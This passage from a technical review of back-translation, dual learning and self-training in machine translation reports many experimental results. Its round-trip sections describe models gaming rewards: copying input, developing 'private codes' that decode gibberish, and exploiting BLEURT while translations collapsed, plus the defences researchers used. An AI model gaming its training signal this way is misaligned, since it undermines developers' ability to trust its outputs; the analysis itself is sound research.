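Marie and colleagues then put the tag on test sentences. Scores fell by 2.0 to 11.1 points on original text, but rose on translated text in six of eight tests. This confirms that the tag marks the type of source text for the model. None of their systems used noised sentences, however, so only Caswell and colleagues' experiments separate the two explanations of noise. Those experiments did not cover sampling, which produces real alternative wordings as well as mistakes, so variety may still contribute to the gains that Edunov and colleagues found.

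BLEU probably exaggerates how much back-translation harms the translation of original text. According to *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained with Back Translation*, professional translators judged that back-translation improved the translation of both original text and translationese, because the output was more fluent. The reference translations for original text are translationese, so the added fluency does not raise BLEU scores.

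Marie and colleagues found that, with only 200,000 real sentence pairs, plain back-translation helped on both original and translated text, and a tag usually made little difference. They suggest that very poor back-translations don't resemble human translations enough to cause confusion. A developer with little parallel data therefore needs a tag less, though adding one would do little harm.

Another interpretation is that the tag marks text first written in the target language. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) tested this by using a classifier to find real pairs whose target side also appeared to be original, and tagging those too. This improved on ordinary tagging by at most 0.2 BLEU.

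Abdulmumin, Galadanci and Garba (2019), in *Tag-less Back-Translation*, also kept the two kinds of data apart, by training a model on synthetic pairs first and then on real ones. On two small datasets, this beat plain back-translation by 1.6 points for Vietnamese to English and 3.0 for German to English, and they report that it beat tagging too. Much of the advantage depended on building the model's vocabulary from both kinds of data. Without this step, the method beat plain back-translation by only 0.5 and 0.2 points.

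### Larger systems and new kinds of language

In *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the NLLB Team tagged the training data for a model that translates between 200 languages. They used separate tags for sentence pairs found automatically on the web, back-translations by neural models, and back-translations by older statistical models. They compared this scheme with a single tag and with no tags, and the results supported tagging. Researchers still use back-translation with large language models, as *Back-Translation Still Matters* (2026) does for languages with little parallel data.

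Back-translation also works when the sentences are not text. In *Direct Translation Between Sign Languages*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used it to translate between American, Chinese and German Sign Language. Existing collections had at most 2,274 training pairs for any two of these languages, but each language had many recordings with written transcripts. For a recording in American Sign Language, for example, they translated the English transcript into Chinese, had a model generate Chinese signing from it, and used that signing as the input and the original recording as the output. This produced 112,324 pairs, all with real signing as the output.

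Wu and colleagues compared their direct system with a chain of three models that converts signing to text, translates the text, and converts the translation to signing. On existing test pairs, the direct system scored 1.9 to 3.9 BLEU higher in all six directions, measured on text that another model recovered from the generated signing. It was also 2.6 times as fast.

The synthetic inputs come from written transcripts, which may omit facial expressions and the use of space, so the model gets little practice in interpreting either, even though the targets are real. In three of the 15 examples that Wu and colleagues inspected, it produced the same video for different inputs, which suggests that it was sometimes ignoring the source, much as Sennrich and colleagues' model did after training on too many empty sources. The evaluation was entirely automatic, and no signers judged whether they could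 understand the results.

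## Iterative back-translation, dual learning and unsupervised translation

In ordinary back-translation, the reverse model generates training data for the forward model only once. But the improved forward model could then generate training data for the reverse model. Researchers have used this idea both with millions of real sentence pairs and with none. With fewer real pairs, the method depends more on agreement between the two models, which can occur even when neither is translating.

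### Two directions taking turns

Hoang, Koehn and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation*, let the two directions take turns. For English and German, the procedure is:

1. Train an English-to-German model on the real pairs.
2. Have it translate monolingual English text, and train a German-to-English model on the resulting pairs and the real ones.
3. Have that model translate monolingual German text, and retrain the English-to-German model on those pairs and the real ones.
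4. Repeat from step 2 with the newer models.

In every round, both models learn to produce sentences that people wrote, and the real pairs stay in the training set. Hoang and colleagues call this a form of co-training. Mistakes do less harm here than in Blum and Mitchell's version, because one model's mistakes become the other's inputs instead of its targets.

Repeating the process can help only if a better reverse model makes better training data. To test this, Hoang and colleagues stopped training the reverse model at three points and used each version to back-translate the same amount of news text.

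| Reverse model | German to English: reverse / final BLEU | English to German: reverse / final BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / 29.6 | – / 23.7 |
| Stopped very early | 10.6 / 29.6 | 14.5 / 23.7 |
| Stopped early | 21.0 / 31.1 | 26.2 / 25.2 |
| Fully trained | 23.7 / 32.5 | 29.1 / 25.9 |

Back-translations from the weakest models were useless. Sennrich and colleagues found a weaker effect, but even their weakest reverse model was reasonably good.

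A second round raised the scores by another 0.5 to 1.1 BLEU, depending on the translation direction and the size of the final system. The best German-to-English system reached 36.5, compared with 35.1 for the winner of the previous year's competition. The second round also used a deeper network for the reverse model, so not all of the gain came from repetition.

The experiments with only 100,000 real pairs show more clearly where the gains stop.

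| Training data | French to English | English to French | Farsi to English | English to Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 16.7 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 16.4 |
| Back-translation | 22.1 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| One more round | 22.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 17.1 |
| Two more rounds | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 17.2 |
| Back-translation by a phrase-based system | 23.7 | 23.5 | 21.8 | 16.8 |

One extra round added between 0.4 and 1.2 points, and another changed no score by more than 0.1. A likely reason is that further rounds improve only the synthetic inputs, while the human-written outputs are equally good in every round. For French, a single round with an older phrase-based system beat neural systems after any number of rounds, perhaps because phrase-based systems work better with so few pairs. The gains for Farsi were small throughout. Hoang and colleagues suggest that Farsi is harder to translate,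 or that the mixture of subjects limited the gains, because the real pairs came from news and technical talks and the monolingual text only from news.

### Dual learning as a game

*Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a tighter loop, described as a game between a player who knows only English and one who knows only French. The first player sends an English sentence, which a model translates into French. The second player has never seen the original and can judge only whether the message is natural French. A reverse model translates it back into English, and the first player compares the result with the original. The game is also played starting from French sentences.

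In the actual system, a French language model does the second player's job. The first player's verdict is the probability that the reverse model gives to the original sentence. If *s* is the original and *s*<sub>mid</sub> the French sentence in between, the reward is

$$r=\alpha\,\log P_{\text{LM}}(s_{\text{mid}})+(1-\alpha)\,\log P(s\mid s_{\text{mid}})$$

The first term measures fluency and the second measures how well the original can be recovered. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.005, so recovery gets nearly all the weight.

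The reverse model learns to produce *s* from *s*<sub>mid</sub>, which is plain back-translation. The forward model trains on its own output *s*<sub>mid</sub>, as in self-training, and the reward determines how strongly training favours that sentence over the alternatives. *Do all Roads Lead to Rome?* (2020) also links iterative back-translation to the recovery term, and adds that dual learning also needs a warm start, meaning models that can already translate to some extent.

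Xia and colleagues got theirs by training on either 12 million English–French pairs or a tenth of them. At the start of the game, half of each batch still consisted of real pairs. They reduced that share gradually until the models were training on monolingual sentences alone. These are the BLEU scores:

| System | English to French, all pairs | French to English, all pairs | English to French, a tenth | French to English, a tenth |
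|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 29.92 | 27.49 | 25.32 | 22.27 |
| Back-translation | 30.40 | 27.66 | 25.63 | 23.24 |
| Dual learning | 32.06 | 29.78 | 28.73 | 27.50 |

In French-to-English translation, dual learning with a tenth of the sentence pairs matched ordinary training with all of them. The comparison with back-translation is less convincing because Xia and colleagues may have used a weak version of it. Back-translation added at most one BLEU point in their experiments, while Sennrich and colleagues had gained about three with it for English to German.

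Others got mixed results with dual learning. Hoang and colleagues "extensively experimented" with their own implementation and got no gains. The system in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) successfully used dual learning on both monolingual and parallel data, but it also used other techniques, so its success is only weak evidence for dual learning alone.

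### What a round trip proves

Xia and colleagues also measured how well sentences were recovered after being translated into the other language and back. With a tenth of the sentence pairs, dual learning raised the BLEU score of the English–French–English round trip from 28.28 to 48.94, but it improved English-to-French translation by only 3.4 points. Ordinary models trained on all 12 million pairs scored lower than the dual-learning system on the same round trip (39.92) but higher on English-to-French translation (29.92 against 28.73). So one system can be much better than another at recovering sentences and still be worse at translating them.

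Part of the difference is probably stylistic. One test sentence began "The majority of the growth". Before dual learning, the system translated this as "La plus grande partie de la croissance", which is good French, and then translated it back as "Most of the growth". After dual learning, it produced "La majorité de la croissance", which it translated back as "The majority of growth". A literal translation keeps more of the original wording, so it earns a higher reward even where a freer one would be just as good.

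A worse problem is that the models can recover a sentence perfectly without translating it. If both copy their input, every English sentence comes back unchanged. The models can also make errors that cancel out. Suppose the English-to-French model always writes "jeudi" (Thursday) for "Tuesday" and "mardi" (Tuesday) for "Thursday", and the reverse model undoes the swap. "The meeting is on Tuesday" becomes "La réunion est jeudi", which then becomes "The meeting is on Tuesday". The French is fluent and the recovery is perfect, but the French sentence gives the wrong day.

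There are a great many such codes. Let *f* be a correct translator into French and *g* a reverse translator that recovers every sentence, so that *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x*. Let σ be any rule that swaps French sentences for one another without ever mapping two to the same one. Now replace *f* with a model that applies σ after translating, and *g* with one that undoes σ first:

$$g(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(f(x))))=g(f(x))=x$$

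The new pair also recovers every sentence. Consistency alone therefore cannot distinguish the correct translators from any of their scrambled versions, so another part of the method must do so.

Human-written outputs do not stop the two models in iterative back-translation from reinforcing a shared error. In the example of the two models that swap the days, the reverse model turns the real French sentence "La réunion est jeudi" into "The meeting is on Tuesday", and the forward model then trains to produce "jeudi" from "Tuesday". The same happens in the other direction, so each round reinforces the swap. Two models that copy their input would reinforce each other just as well, since the two sides of each synthetic pair would be identical. Only the real pairs provide evidence against either error, which is a good reason to keep them in every round, as Hoang and colleagues did. A few pairs that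 mention Tuesday may be enough to correct the swap for that word. Swaps are most likely to survive among words that are rare or absent in the parallel data.

Dual learning has a language model to catch bad French, and copied English is very bad French. But the weight on that term is tiny. Suppose the original is "The train is late", and the two terms of the reward have the following (invented) values:

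| Intermediate sentence | Fluency | Recovery | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le train est en retard. | −14 | −2 | −2.06 |
| Le train est tard. | −20 | −5 | −5.08 |
| The train is late. (the reverse model expects French) | −40 | −8 | −8.16 |
| The train is late. (the reverse model copies) | −40 | −0.1 | −0.30 |

With α at 0.005, one unit of recovery counts as much as 199 units of fluency. Once the reverse model has learned to copy, copying earns by far the highest reward, however poor the French. The main protection is therefore the warm start, because the reverse model begins as a real French-to-English translator and the forward model's most likely outputs are already French. A larger α would penalise copying properly but would do little about the swapped days, since "La réunion est jeudi" is as good a French sentence as "La réunion est mardi". The swap would lower a language model's score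 only in phrases such as "lundi, jeudi, mercredi", where the days are out of order.

A successful round trip is stronger evidence of a correct translation when the return model was trained separately on real sentence pairs and stays fixed while the forward model trains. A private code works only if both models use it, and a fixed model won't learn one. Co-training relies on the same kind of separation.

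A failed round trip doesn't prove much either, since the low score may come from an error in one of the models or just from a synonym. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", which a model correctly translates into German with "schnelle" for "quick". If the reverse model then translates "schnelle" as "fast", the English no longer matches the original, and the correct German translation loses reward.

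### Translation without any sentence pairs

*Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2018) and *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2018) showed that translation systems can be trained without real pairs, at least for some languages. This is surprising if real pairs are what rules out private codes. The systems in both papers combine three components.

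The process starts with a rough correspondence between the words of the two languages. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. "Cat" lies close to "dog" and far from "parliament", and the equivalent French words form much the same pattern. An algorithm can therefore rotate one language's embeddings until they roughly fit the other's, then pair the words that lie closest together to produce a crude dictionary automatically. Lample and colleagues used such a dictionary to translate word by word as a first step, while Artetxe and colleagues built the aligned embeddings into the model itself.

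Word-by-word translations have the wrong word order and often lack words that the other language needs. The second ingredient, denoising, addresses these errors. The system deletes or shuffles words in real sentences from each language and learns to restore the originals, for example turning "train the late is" into "The train is late". It becomes a kind of language model that can repair broken sentences, including word-by-word translations, which have similar errors.

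Iterative back-translation then improves these rough translators round by round. Lample and colleagues added a classifier that predicts a sentence's language from the model's internal representation. They trained the model to make the classifier fail, which encourages a common representation for both languages.

Denoising and the initial dictionary guard against different shortcuts. Denoising trains the system to write real French whenever the output should be French, which discourages copying. The initial dictionary links "Tuesday" to a particular French word, as real pairs do in the other methods, but its accuracy depends on how well the two maps fit each other. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" appear in nearly the same contexts, so a slightly wrong rotation could easily swap them, and iterative back-translation would then preserve the mistake.

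The first scores were modest. On English–French, Lample and colleagues reported 32.8 BLEU for short image captions and 15.1 for news. Artetxe and colleagues, also testing on news, reached 15.56 from French to English and 10.21 from German to English. Adding just 100,000 real sentence pairs raised their scores to 21.81 and 15.24.

These languages are all related, share an alphabet and have enormous amounts of similar text online. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) found that performance deteriorated rapidly when the texts in the two languages came from different domains, such as news and parliamentary debates. Performance also fell when the languages used different scripts, and was very poor for language pairs that actually lack parallel data. Random variation in training the word embeddings could also change the results dramatically. These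 findings are what one would expect if the method depends on the two languages' word embeddings having the same shape. Even within one language, "vote" appears near different words in football reports than in parliamentary records, so its embedding would differ between them.

*When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (2020) reached a similar conclusion from ten translation tasks. In all of them, systems trained with 50,000 real sentence pairs did better than the best unsupervised system. More rounds of training don't solve the problem, because even carefully scheduled training "cannot recover from a bad optimum if the initial model is too poor". For a language with little parallel data, paying translators for a few tens of thousands of sentences may well be a better use of money than improving the training loop.

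Unsupervised training can damage a model that already translates. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) applied Lample and colleagues' objectives to a 600-million-parameter model from the No Language Left Behind project, which had already learned from parallel data. For translation out of English, the model's chrF++ score, which is based mainly on overlapping sequences of letters, rose from 18.03 to 20.82 for Dyula, a West African language, but fell from 43.07 to 39.79 for Bhojpuri.

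### Round-trip rewards for large language models

Large language models have revived dual learning, partly because a pretrained model can already translate in both directions, which makes the warm start easier. One model can therefore do both translation tasks. But every update then changes both directions, which makes it easier for them to develop a shared code that lets the model reconstruct the original sentence from a poor translation.

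Cheng, She and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Long-Context Translation via Self-Supervised Dual Learning*, used the method for whole documents, where models tend to leave out passages without any visible sign. Human translations of long documents are scarce, so they trained the model on 100,000 English documents of 500 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) without translations. For each document, the model writes several Chinese versions and translates each back into English. If a Chinese version omits a paragraph, the paragraph cannot reappear in the English, and the reward falls.

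Cheng and colleagues describe both of the cheats above, and call the private code "unnatural encoding", meaning gibberish that the model can nevertheless decode. Their reward has a separate defence against each. A program checks the language of the translation in short overlapping windows, because a long translation may copy only a few passages. If too many windows are in the wrong language, the reward is −1 whatever the round trip looks like. Otherwise the reward is

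$$r=R_{\text{rec}}+R_{\text{flu}}$$

*R*<sub>rec</sub> is the BLEU score between the original English and the recovered English. *R*<sub>flu</sub> is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a reference model, such as the model before this training, assigns to the tokens of the Chinese text. Gibberish gets a low *R*<sub>flu</sub> because a reference model that never learned the code assigns it low probability.

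Training raised the average BLEU score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, from 49.21 to 55.10, and that of a related 30-billion-parameter model from 51.99 to 58.49. At least 99.5% of the output stayed in the right language throughout training, so the models did not learn to copy their input. The BLEU scores measure similarity to translations by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gains might partly reflect a shift towards its style. GPT-5.2, which marked the translations for errors, also gave the new ones higher scores at every document length, but the gain was smaller for the longest documents (from 52.1 to 55.7 out of 100) than for the shortest (from 81.3 to 86.1).

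In another test, a separate model answered questions about each document after the document had been translated into Chinese and back. The share of documents with at least one wrong answer fell from 24% to 17%. This is good evidence that the Chinese versions retained more information, but it does not rule out a code, because the same model translated in both directions. Stronger evidence comes from languages not used in training. Translations from English into Thai, Japanese, German and Spanish improved by 1.0 to 2.1 BLEU, and a code for Chinese would not have helped with those languages. Cheng and colleagues warn, however, that their method may push a model towards more literal translations, as in Xia and colleagues' French example.

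The loop still could not give a model an ability it lacked at the start. Cheng and colleagues also trained LMT-60-8B, a model specialised in translating single sentences. Its score rose from 33.36 to 51.34 on documents of up to 1,000 tokens, but only from 0.02 to 0.30 on documents of more than 8,000 tokens.

The choice of recovery measure also matters. Attia and Fikri's method has a model translate English sentences into another language and back, and rewards it for recovering the originals. It uses no human-written text in the other language. They first compared the recovered sentences with the originals using chrF++. Across six languages, from Russian to Central Aymara, the average translation score rose from 33.5 to 36.5 for the smaller of two models and from 35.5 to 38.2 for the larger. Ordinary back-translation did about as well (36.2 and 38.4), but needed human-written text in each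 target language.

They then tried BLEURT, a neural network that estimates how close two sentences are in meaning. In principle, it should accept "fast" in place of "quick". In training on Central Aymara, the model soon learned to produce English that BLEURT rated highly while its Aymara translations collapsed. Counting overlapping letters is crude, but it is harder to exploit than a learned measure, which has errors that training amplifies.

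She and colleagues used round-trip BLEU to train Seed-X-7B, a translation model, in 28 languages. Its average score on COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, rose from 87.0 to 89.1. Human experts then rated the trained model at 3.67 out of 4, about the same as GPT-4o and above Google Translate at 3.44. They did not rate the original model, so the automatic scores are the only evidence of how much the training contributed. The set-up also included 7,000 entries of parallel data, so it was not entirely free of human translations.

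They also extended the idea to mathematics, where a full round trip is impossible because many questions share the same answer. Their method hides one number in the problem and has the model work it out from the answer and the remaining numbers. For example, if a box holds 3 red balls and 5 blue ones and the model's total is 8, it should be able to recover the hidden 5 from the 8 and the 3. Training with this reward raised Qwen3-4B's average on four competition-level tests from 67.9% to 74.4%.

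Private codes exist in arithmetic too. Suppose a model always treats a week as having 1,440 minutes, the length of a day. Asked how many minutes there are in three weeks, it answers 4,320. Asked how many weeks make up 4,320 minutes, it answers three, so the wrong answer passes the test. Such errors seem to have been uncommon enough in She and colleagues' data to do little harm. In a separate experiment, a model trained with their reward reached about 35% accuracy, nearly the same as one trained on the same problems with the correct answers supplied. They also filtered the hidden numbers, keeping only those that the answer determines uniquely and the model can realistically recover. Without this filter, average accuracy fell by 3.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 5.4 for Qwen3-4B.

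## Forward translation and the role of noise

Back-translation needs monolingual text in the target language, and some languages have little of it. For an English-to-Nepali system, He and colleagues had 68 million English sentences from Wikipedia but only 3.6 million Nepali sentences. In forward translation, a model translates the English sentences into Nepali, and a student is trained to produce those translations from the English.

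### Learning from a larger teacher

Distillation also trains a student on machine translations, but the teacher is a larger and better model. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) used a teacher with 221 million parameters to translate the English side of four million English–German pairs by beam search, then trained a student with 84 million parameters on the results. The student scored 19.0 BLEU, compared with 19.5 for the teacher and 17.6 for the same small model trained on the human translations. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, still describes the method this way, along with a word-level version in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

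For the small model, machine translations were better targets than human ones. Kim and Rush's explanation is that a sentence has many possible translations, and a small model wastes parameters trying to cover them all. After distillation, the student assigned an average of 16.9% of the total probability to the translation it found by greedy search, up from 0.9%. But the student's perplexity on the human translations in the test set rose from 8.2 to 22.7, so it had become worse at predicting them even though its BLEU score improved.

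Kim and Rush also trained the teacher on its own translations, using human translations to select them. For each sentence, the teacher produced a list of candidates, and they kept the one closest to the human translation. The teacher's score rose from 17.7 to 19.6 with greedy search, and from 19.5 to 19.8 with beam search.

### Freezing the decoder

Ordinary forward translation has neither a better teacher nor human translations to help select among the teacher's outputs. The student learns to reproduce the previous model's translations, including the mistakes. Zhang and Zong (2016), in *Exploiting Source-side Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, tried to limit the effect of these mistakes. Their Chinese-to-English model had an encoder, which converts the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the translation from those numbers. They proposed freezing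 the decoder's parameters during training on synthetic pairs, so that only the encoder learned from those pairs. They expected the encoder to benefit from seeing familiar words in many new arrangements.

Zhang and Zong ranked 6.5 million Chinese sentences by how many of their words appeared in the parallel data. Adding the top half raised the average score on three test sets from 29.0 to 32.0 BLEU, but adding all 6.5 million lowered it to 28.4. They concluded that only closely related text helps. The model probably also translated the less familiar sentences worse, and freezing the decoder cannot stop the encoder from learning from bad translations.

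Burlot and Yvon later compared forward translation with and without a frozen decoder. In five of six tests, freezing the decoder made no difference or lowered the score by up to 0.24 BLEU. (The sixth score fell from 22.52 to 13.61, which may be a misprint, since they conclude that freezing seems to do no harm.) The synthetic outputs therefore did not noticeably damage the decoder, at least in a system that had already trained on four million real pairs.

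### Why exact imitation changes nothing

He and colleagues asked how a model could improve by training on its own translations at all. Suppose the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, with parameters θ\*, and trains on translations *y* sampled from the teacher's own probabilities for a source sentence *x*. The average direction in which training moves the parameters is

$$\sum_y p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*}=\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*}=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

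The first step holds because the slope of log *p* is the slope of *p* divided by *p*, and dividing by *p* cancels the weight in front. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible translations add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the slope of their sum is zero.

For example, suppose a model translates "Der Zug hat Verspätung" as "The train is late" with probability 0.6 and as "The train has delay" with probability 0.4. As with the cat photograph earlier, training on the first translation raises its log-odds by 0.4, and training on the second lowers the first's log-odds by 0.6 (with a step size of 1). Ten typical samples contain six of the first and four of the second, so the changes cancel (6 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = 0) and the clumsy second translation stays just as likely as before.

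The identity rules out both improvement and confirmation bias, but either becomes possible when the training targets are no longer exact samples. Beam search would choose "The train is late" all ten times here, and training on those outputs would push the model towards that translation. If the clumsy translation had been more likely, training would have reinforced it instead.

The result also requires the student to compute its probabilities the same way the teacher does. The student usually doesn't in practice, because developers turn dropout on for training and off for translation, so the student has to reproduce the teacher's translation with random parts of its network switched off.

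### What produced the gains

To find out which departure from the identity mattered, He and colleagues kept 100,000 of 3.9 million English–German pairs as parallel data and used the English side of the rest as monolingual text. The student started as a copy of the teacher and trained first on the machine-translated pairs alone, then on the real pairs. They varied dropout only in the first step.

| How the first step worked | BLEU after the first step | BLEU after the second step |
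|---|---|---|
| Baseline, real pairs only | – | 15.6 |
| Sampling, no dropout | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Beam search, no dropout | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Sampling, dropout | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Beam search, dropout | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Beam search, input noise, no dropout | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| Beam search, input noise, dropout | 16.6 | 19.3 |

Sampling without dropout comes closest to meeting the conditions of the identity, and it scored almost the same as the baseline after the first step. The later rise to 16.0 may just reflect the extra training on real pairs. In the final scores, beam search adds 0.3 to 0.5 BLEU over sampling, and dropout adds 1.0 to 1.2.

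Input noise adds even more, 1.6 to 1.8 points. The teacher translates a clean English sentence, and the student must produce the same German from a version with some words deleted, masked or shuffled. He et al. call this noisy self-training, and Noisy Student works the same way with images. The noise hardly affected the score measured after the first step, so it seems mainly to prepare the model to learn more from the real pairs. Paraphrasing the English by translating it into German and back worked about as well as deleting, masking or shuffling words. The amount of noise had to be moderate, and He et al. found no way to choose it except by trying several levels on validation data.

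Three rounds of noisy self-training raised the score to 21.4, compared with 20.5 for back-translation with the same number of German sentences. This comparison may be unfair to back-translation, because He and colleagues generated its source sentences by unrestricted sampling, which works poorly with small datasets. When they trained on all 3.9 million real pairs and 20 million other English sentences, noisy self-training raised the score less, from 28.3 to 29.3.

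They also tested the method on writing short summaries. The counterpart of back-translation here is to generate a text from its summary. With 100,000 real examples, noisy self-training raised ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score, from 30.4 to 34.1, while this reverse method reached 32.2. With 640,000 examples, the reverse method scored higher, with 37.3 against 36.6 for noisy self-training.

Confidence filtering mattered less than the order of training. When He and colleagues saved the real pairs for the second step, noisy self-training scored 21.8 using all the machine translations and 21.6 using only the most confident ones, with more of them included in each round. When they mixed real and synthetic pairs throughout training, it scored 18.8 without filtering and 20.0 with it. Finishing on human translations probably corrects many of the errors that a filter would otherwise remove.

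### Smoothing

Noise helps, according to He and colleagues, because it makes the student give similar outputs for similar inputs. Suppose the monolingual text contains "The train to Bonn is late" and "The train to Berlin is late", and the teacher translates only the first one well. Masking the city makes the two inputs identical, so the student can't reproduce both translations exactly. It has to learn a compromise, which will tend to be closer to the good wording if most similar sentences have good translations. This is much the same argument as the one about neighbouring cat photographs.

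Similarity between sentences is hard to measure, so they tested the idea on adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which gives 10,000 possible sums. A small network learned from 250 sums with correct answers, then labelled 4,000 others for its student. The noise was swapping the two numbers.

| Model | Local variation | Difference when the numbers swap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
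| Self-training | 8.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Noisy self-training | 7.3 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Local variation is the standard deviation of the model's answers in a three-by-three block of neighbouring sums, such as 33, 34 or 35 plus 24, 25 or 26. The test error is the average distance from the correct answer. It is measured after the second step, and the other two columns are measured after the first. Correct answers would have a local variation of about 1.2. The baseline's answers varied far more than that, so there was plenty of room for smoothing to help.

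Smoothing can correct mistakes, but it can also spread them. If the model answers 79 to 34 + 25 but gets the neighbouring sums roughly right, smoothing pulls the 79 down towards the correct 59. If the neighbours are wrong and only this answer is right, smoothing pulls it away from 59. He and colleagues show examples of both, and warn that smoothing does not guarantee an improvement in the first step. Extreme smoothing would produce a model that gives the same answer to every sum. In their experiments, though, the second step consistently improved on the baseline, probably because the correct examples remove some of the errors that smoothing leaves.

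As with altered photographs, the noise has to leave the right answer unchanged. Swapping the two numbers works for addition problems, but would train a model to get subtraction wrong. Deleting "not" from an English sentence while keeping its German translation trains the student on an incorrect translation, although such random deletions are presumably rare enough to do little harm.

The translation experiments also fit the smoothing account, since smoothing should help most when it extends to inputs that the human-labelled data do not cover. Noisy self-training on the English side of the 100,000 real pairs, with machine translations as targets, raised BLEU by only 0.4. Using the same number of new English sentences raised it by 1.0, and using 3.8 million raised it by 3.7.

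### Which side should be noisy

Sampling beats beam search in back-translation when parallel data is plentiful, but it does slightly worse in He and colleagues' forward translation. The natural explanation is that the student learns to reproduce errors in its target outputs but only has to tolerate errors in its inputs. For example, the student learns to leave out the spurious "Mr President" from *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* when the phrase is in the input, but would learn to add it if it were in the target output.

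Sennrich and colleagues predicted in 2015 that back-translation would tolerate translation errors better than self-training. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, found evidence for this in French–English news translation, where forward translation was more sensitive than back-translation to the quality of the system that produced the data.

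The comparison of sampling with beam search is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiments also used different amounts of parallel data.

| Experiment | Machine-written side | Real pairs | Beam search | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edunov and colleagues | input | 5.2 million | 31.8 | 33.5 |
| Edunov and colleagues | input | 80,000 | better | worse |
| He and colleagues, with dropout | output | 100,000 | 17.5 | 17.0 |
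| He and colleagues, without dropout | output | 100,000 | 16.3 | 16.0 |

With 80,000 to 100,000 pairs, sampling did worse on either side. A fair test would use sampling for forward translation with millions of real pairs. Kim and Rush had enough data for this test and considered sampling from their teacher, but they kept beam search because it worked well, and they reported no scores for sampling. In back-translation, Graça and colleagues also got poor results from unrestricted sampling, partly because of label smoothing. When they sampled from the reverse model's 50 best translations, the results were better than with beam search.

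The identity also suggests a milder reading of the forward-translation results, in which sampling may do little damage but miss the small gain that beam search provides. Training on exact samples leaves the student roughly where it started.

Noise in the input does not always help. When He and colleagues paired the 100,000 noised English sentences with their real German translations in the first step, the final score fell to 11.3, below the baseline of 15.6. When the targets were machine translations of the same sentences, the score was 16.0. They suggest that machine translations are simpler and easier to learn, an explanation that resembles Kim and Rush's finding about small models. Human outputs are therefore not always better targets when the input is noised and data are scarce.

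*Multi-Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation Through Multidimensional Tagging* (2021) gives two competing explanations for why noise helps back-translation. Noise may add variety, or it may help the model separate helpful signals from harmful ones. The second explanation cannot account for the gain in He et al.'s noisy self-training, which uses only synthetic pairs in the first step and only real pairs in the second. The model has nothing to separate within either step, yet input noise added 1.8 BLEU.

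In forward translation, the evidence supports having the teacher translate clean source text, adding noise only to the student's copy of that text, and making the translations as reliable as possible. There may be exceptions, since *Non-Fluent Synthetic Target-Language Data Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2024) reports a benefit from non-fluent target text.

### Translated text for Indian languages

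Developers now use machine translations as training targets on a far larger scale. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from NVIDIA and the Indian-language research group AI4Bharat, describes a collection of 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 languages, all translated from English documents. A language model trained on this text learns to predict every word, so any translation error becomes part of the target. The method is closer to distillation than to self-training because the translator and the student are different models.

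For the 12 languages with the most resources, Gemma-4-31B-it translates each document, then scores its translation against the English from 0 to 100 and lists the errors. The pipeline keeps translations that score at least 75, sends the others back to the same model for rewriting, and discards those that still score below 75. Translations that passed the first time account for 93% of the Hindi text in Devanagari script, but only 57% of the Kannada text in Kannada script.

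The developers acknowledge that a model grading its own translations may be biased toward its own work. They tested the grader by planting errors, such as changed numbers, reversed meanings and missing information. It was worst at detecting omissions and leftover English, so they adjusted its instructions. The test is useful, but planted errors may be easier to detect than the model's own. People also reviewed samples, starting with 92 Hindi documents, but these reviews do not yet cover all the languages equally.

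The developers compared two training mixtures with the same share of Indian-language text in experiments on the 12 languages. One combined first-pass translations from the new collection with natural web text, and the other used existing public collections, which also include some translated text. The new mixture raised accuracy from 67.7% to 75.7% on school mathematics problems translated from English, but only from 63.2% to 64.5% on questions from Indian examinations. The developers ran training only once for each mixture, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

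In an earlier comparison of public collections, translated text alone scored 60.8% on the Indian examination questions, slightly below the 62.0% for natural web text. A mixture of translated text, web pages and PDF documents scored highest, at 63.3%. The proportions of the natural sources also changed, so the translations may not fully explain the best score.

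## Translated text in test sets and inflated scores

The mixture with new translations into Indian languages helped much more on test questions translated from English than on questions from Indian examinations. These tests differ in subject as well as origin, so the comparison alone proves little. But machine translation researchers had noticed by 2018 that a system's score can depend heavily on whether the test sentences are themselves translations. For a while, it seemed that much of back-translation's apparent success might be an artifact of the test sets.

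### Two halves of a test set

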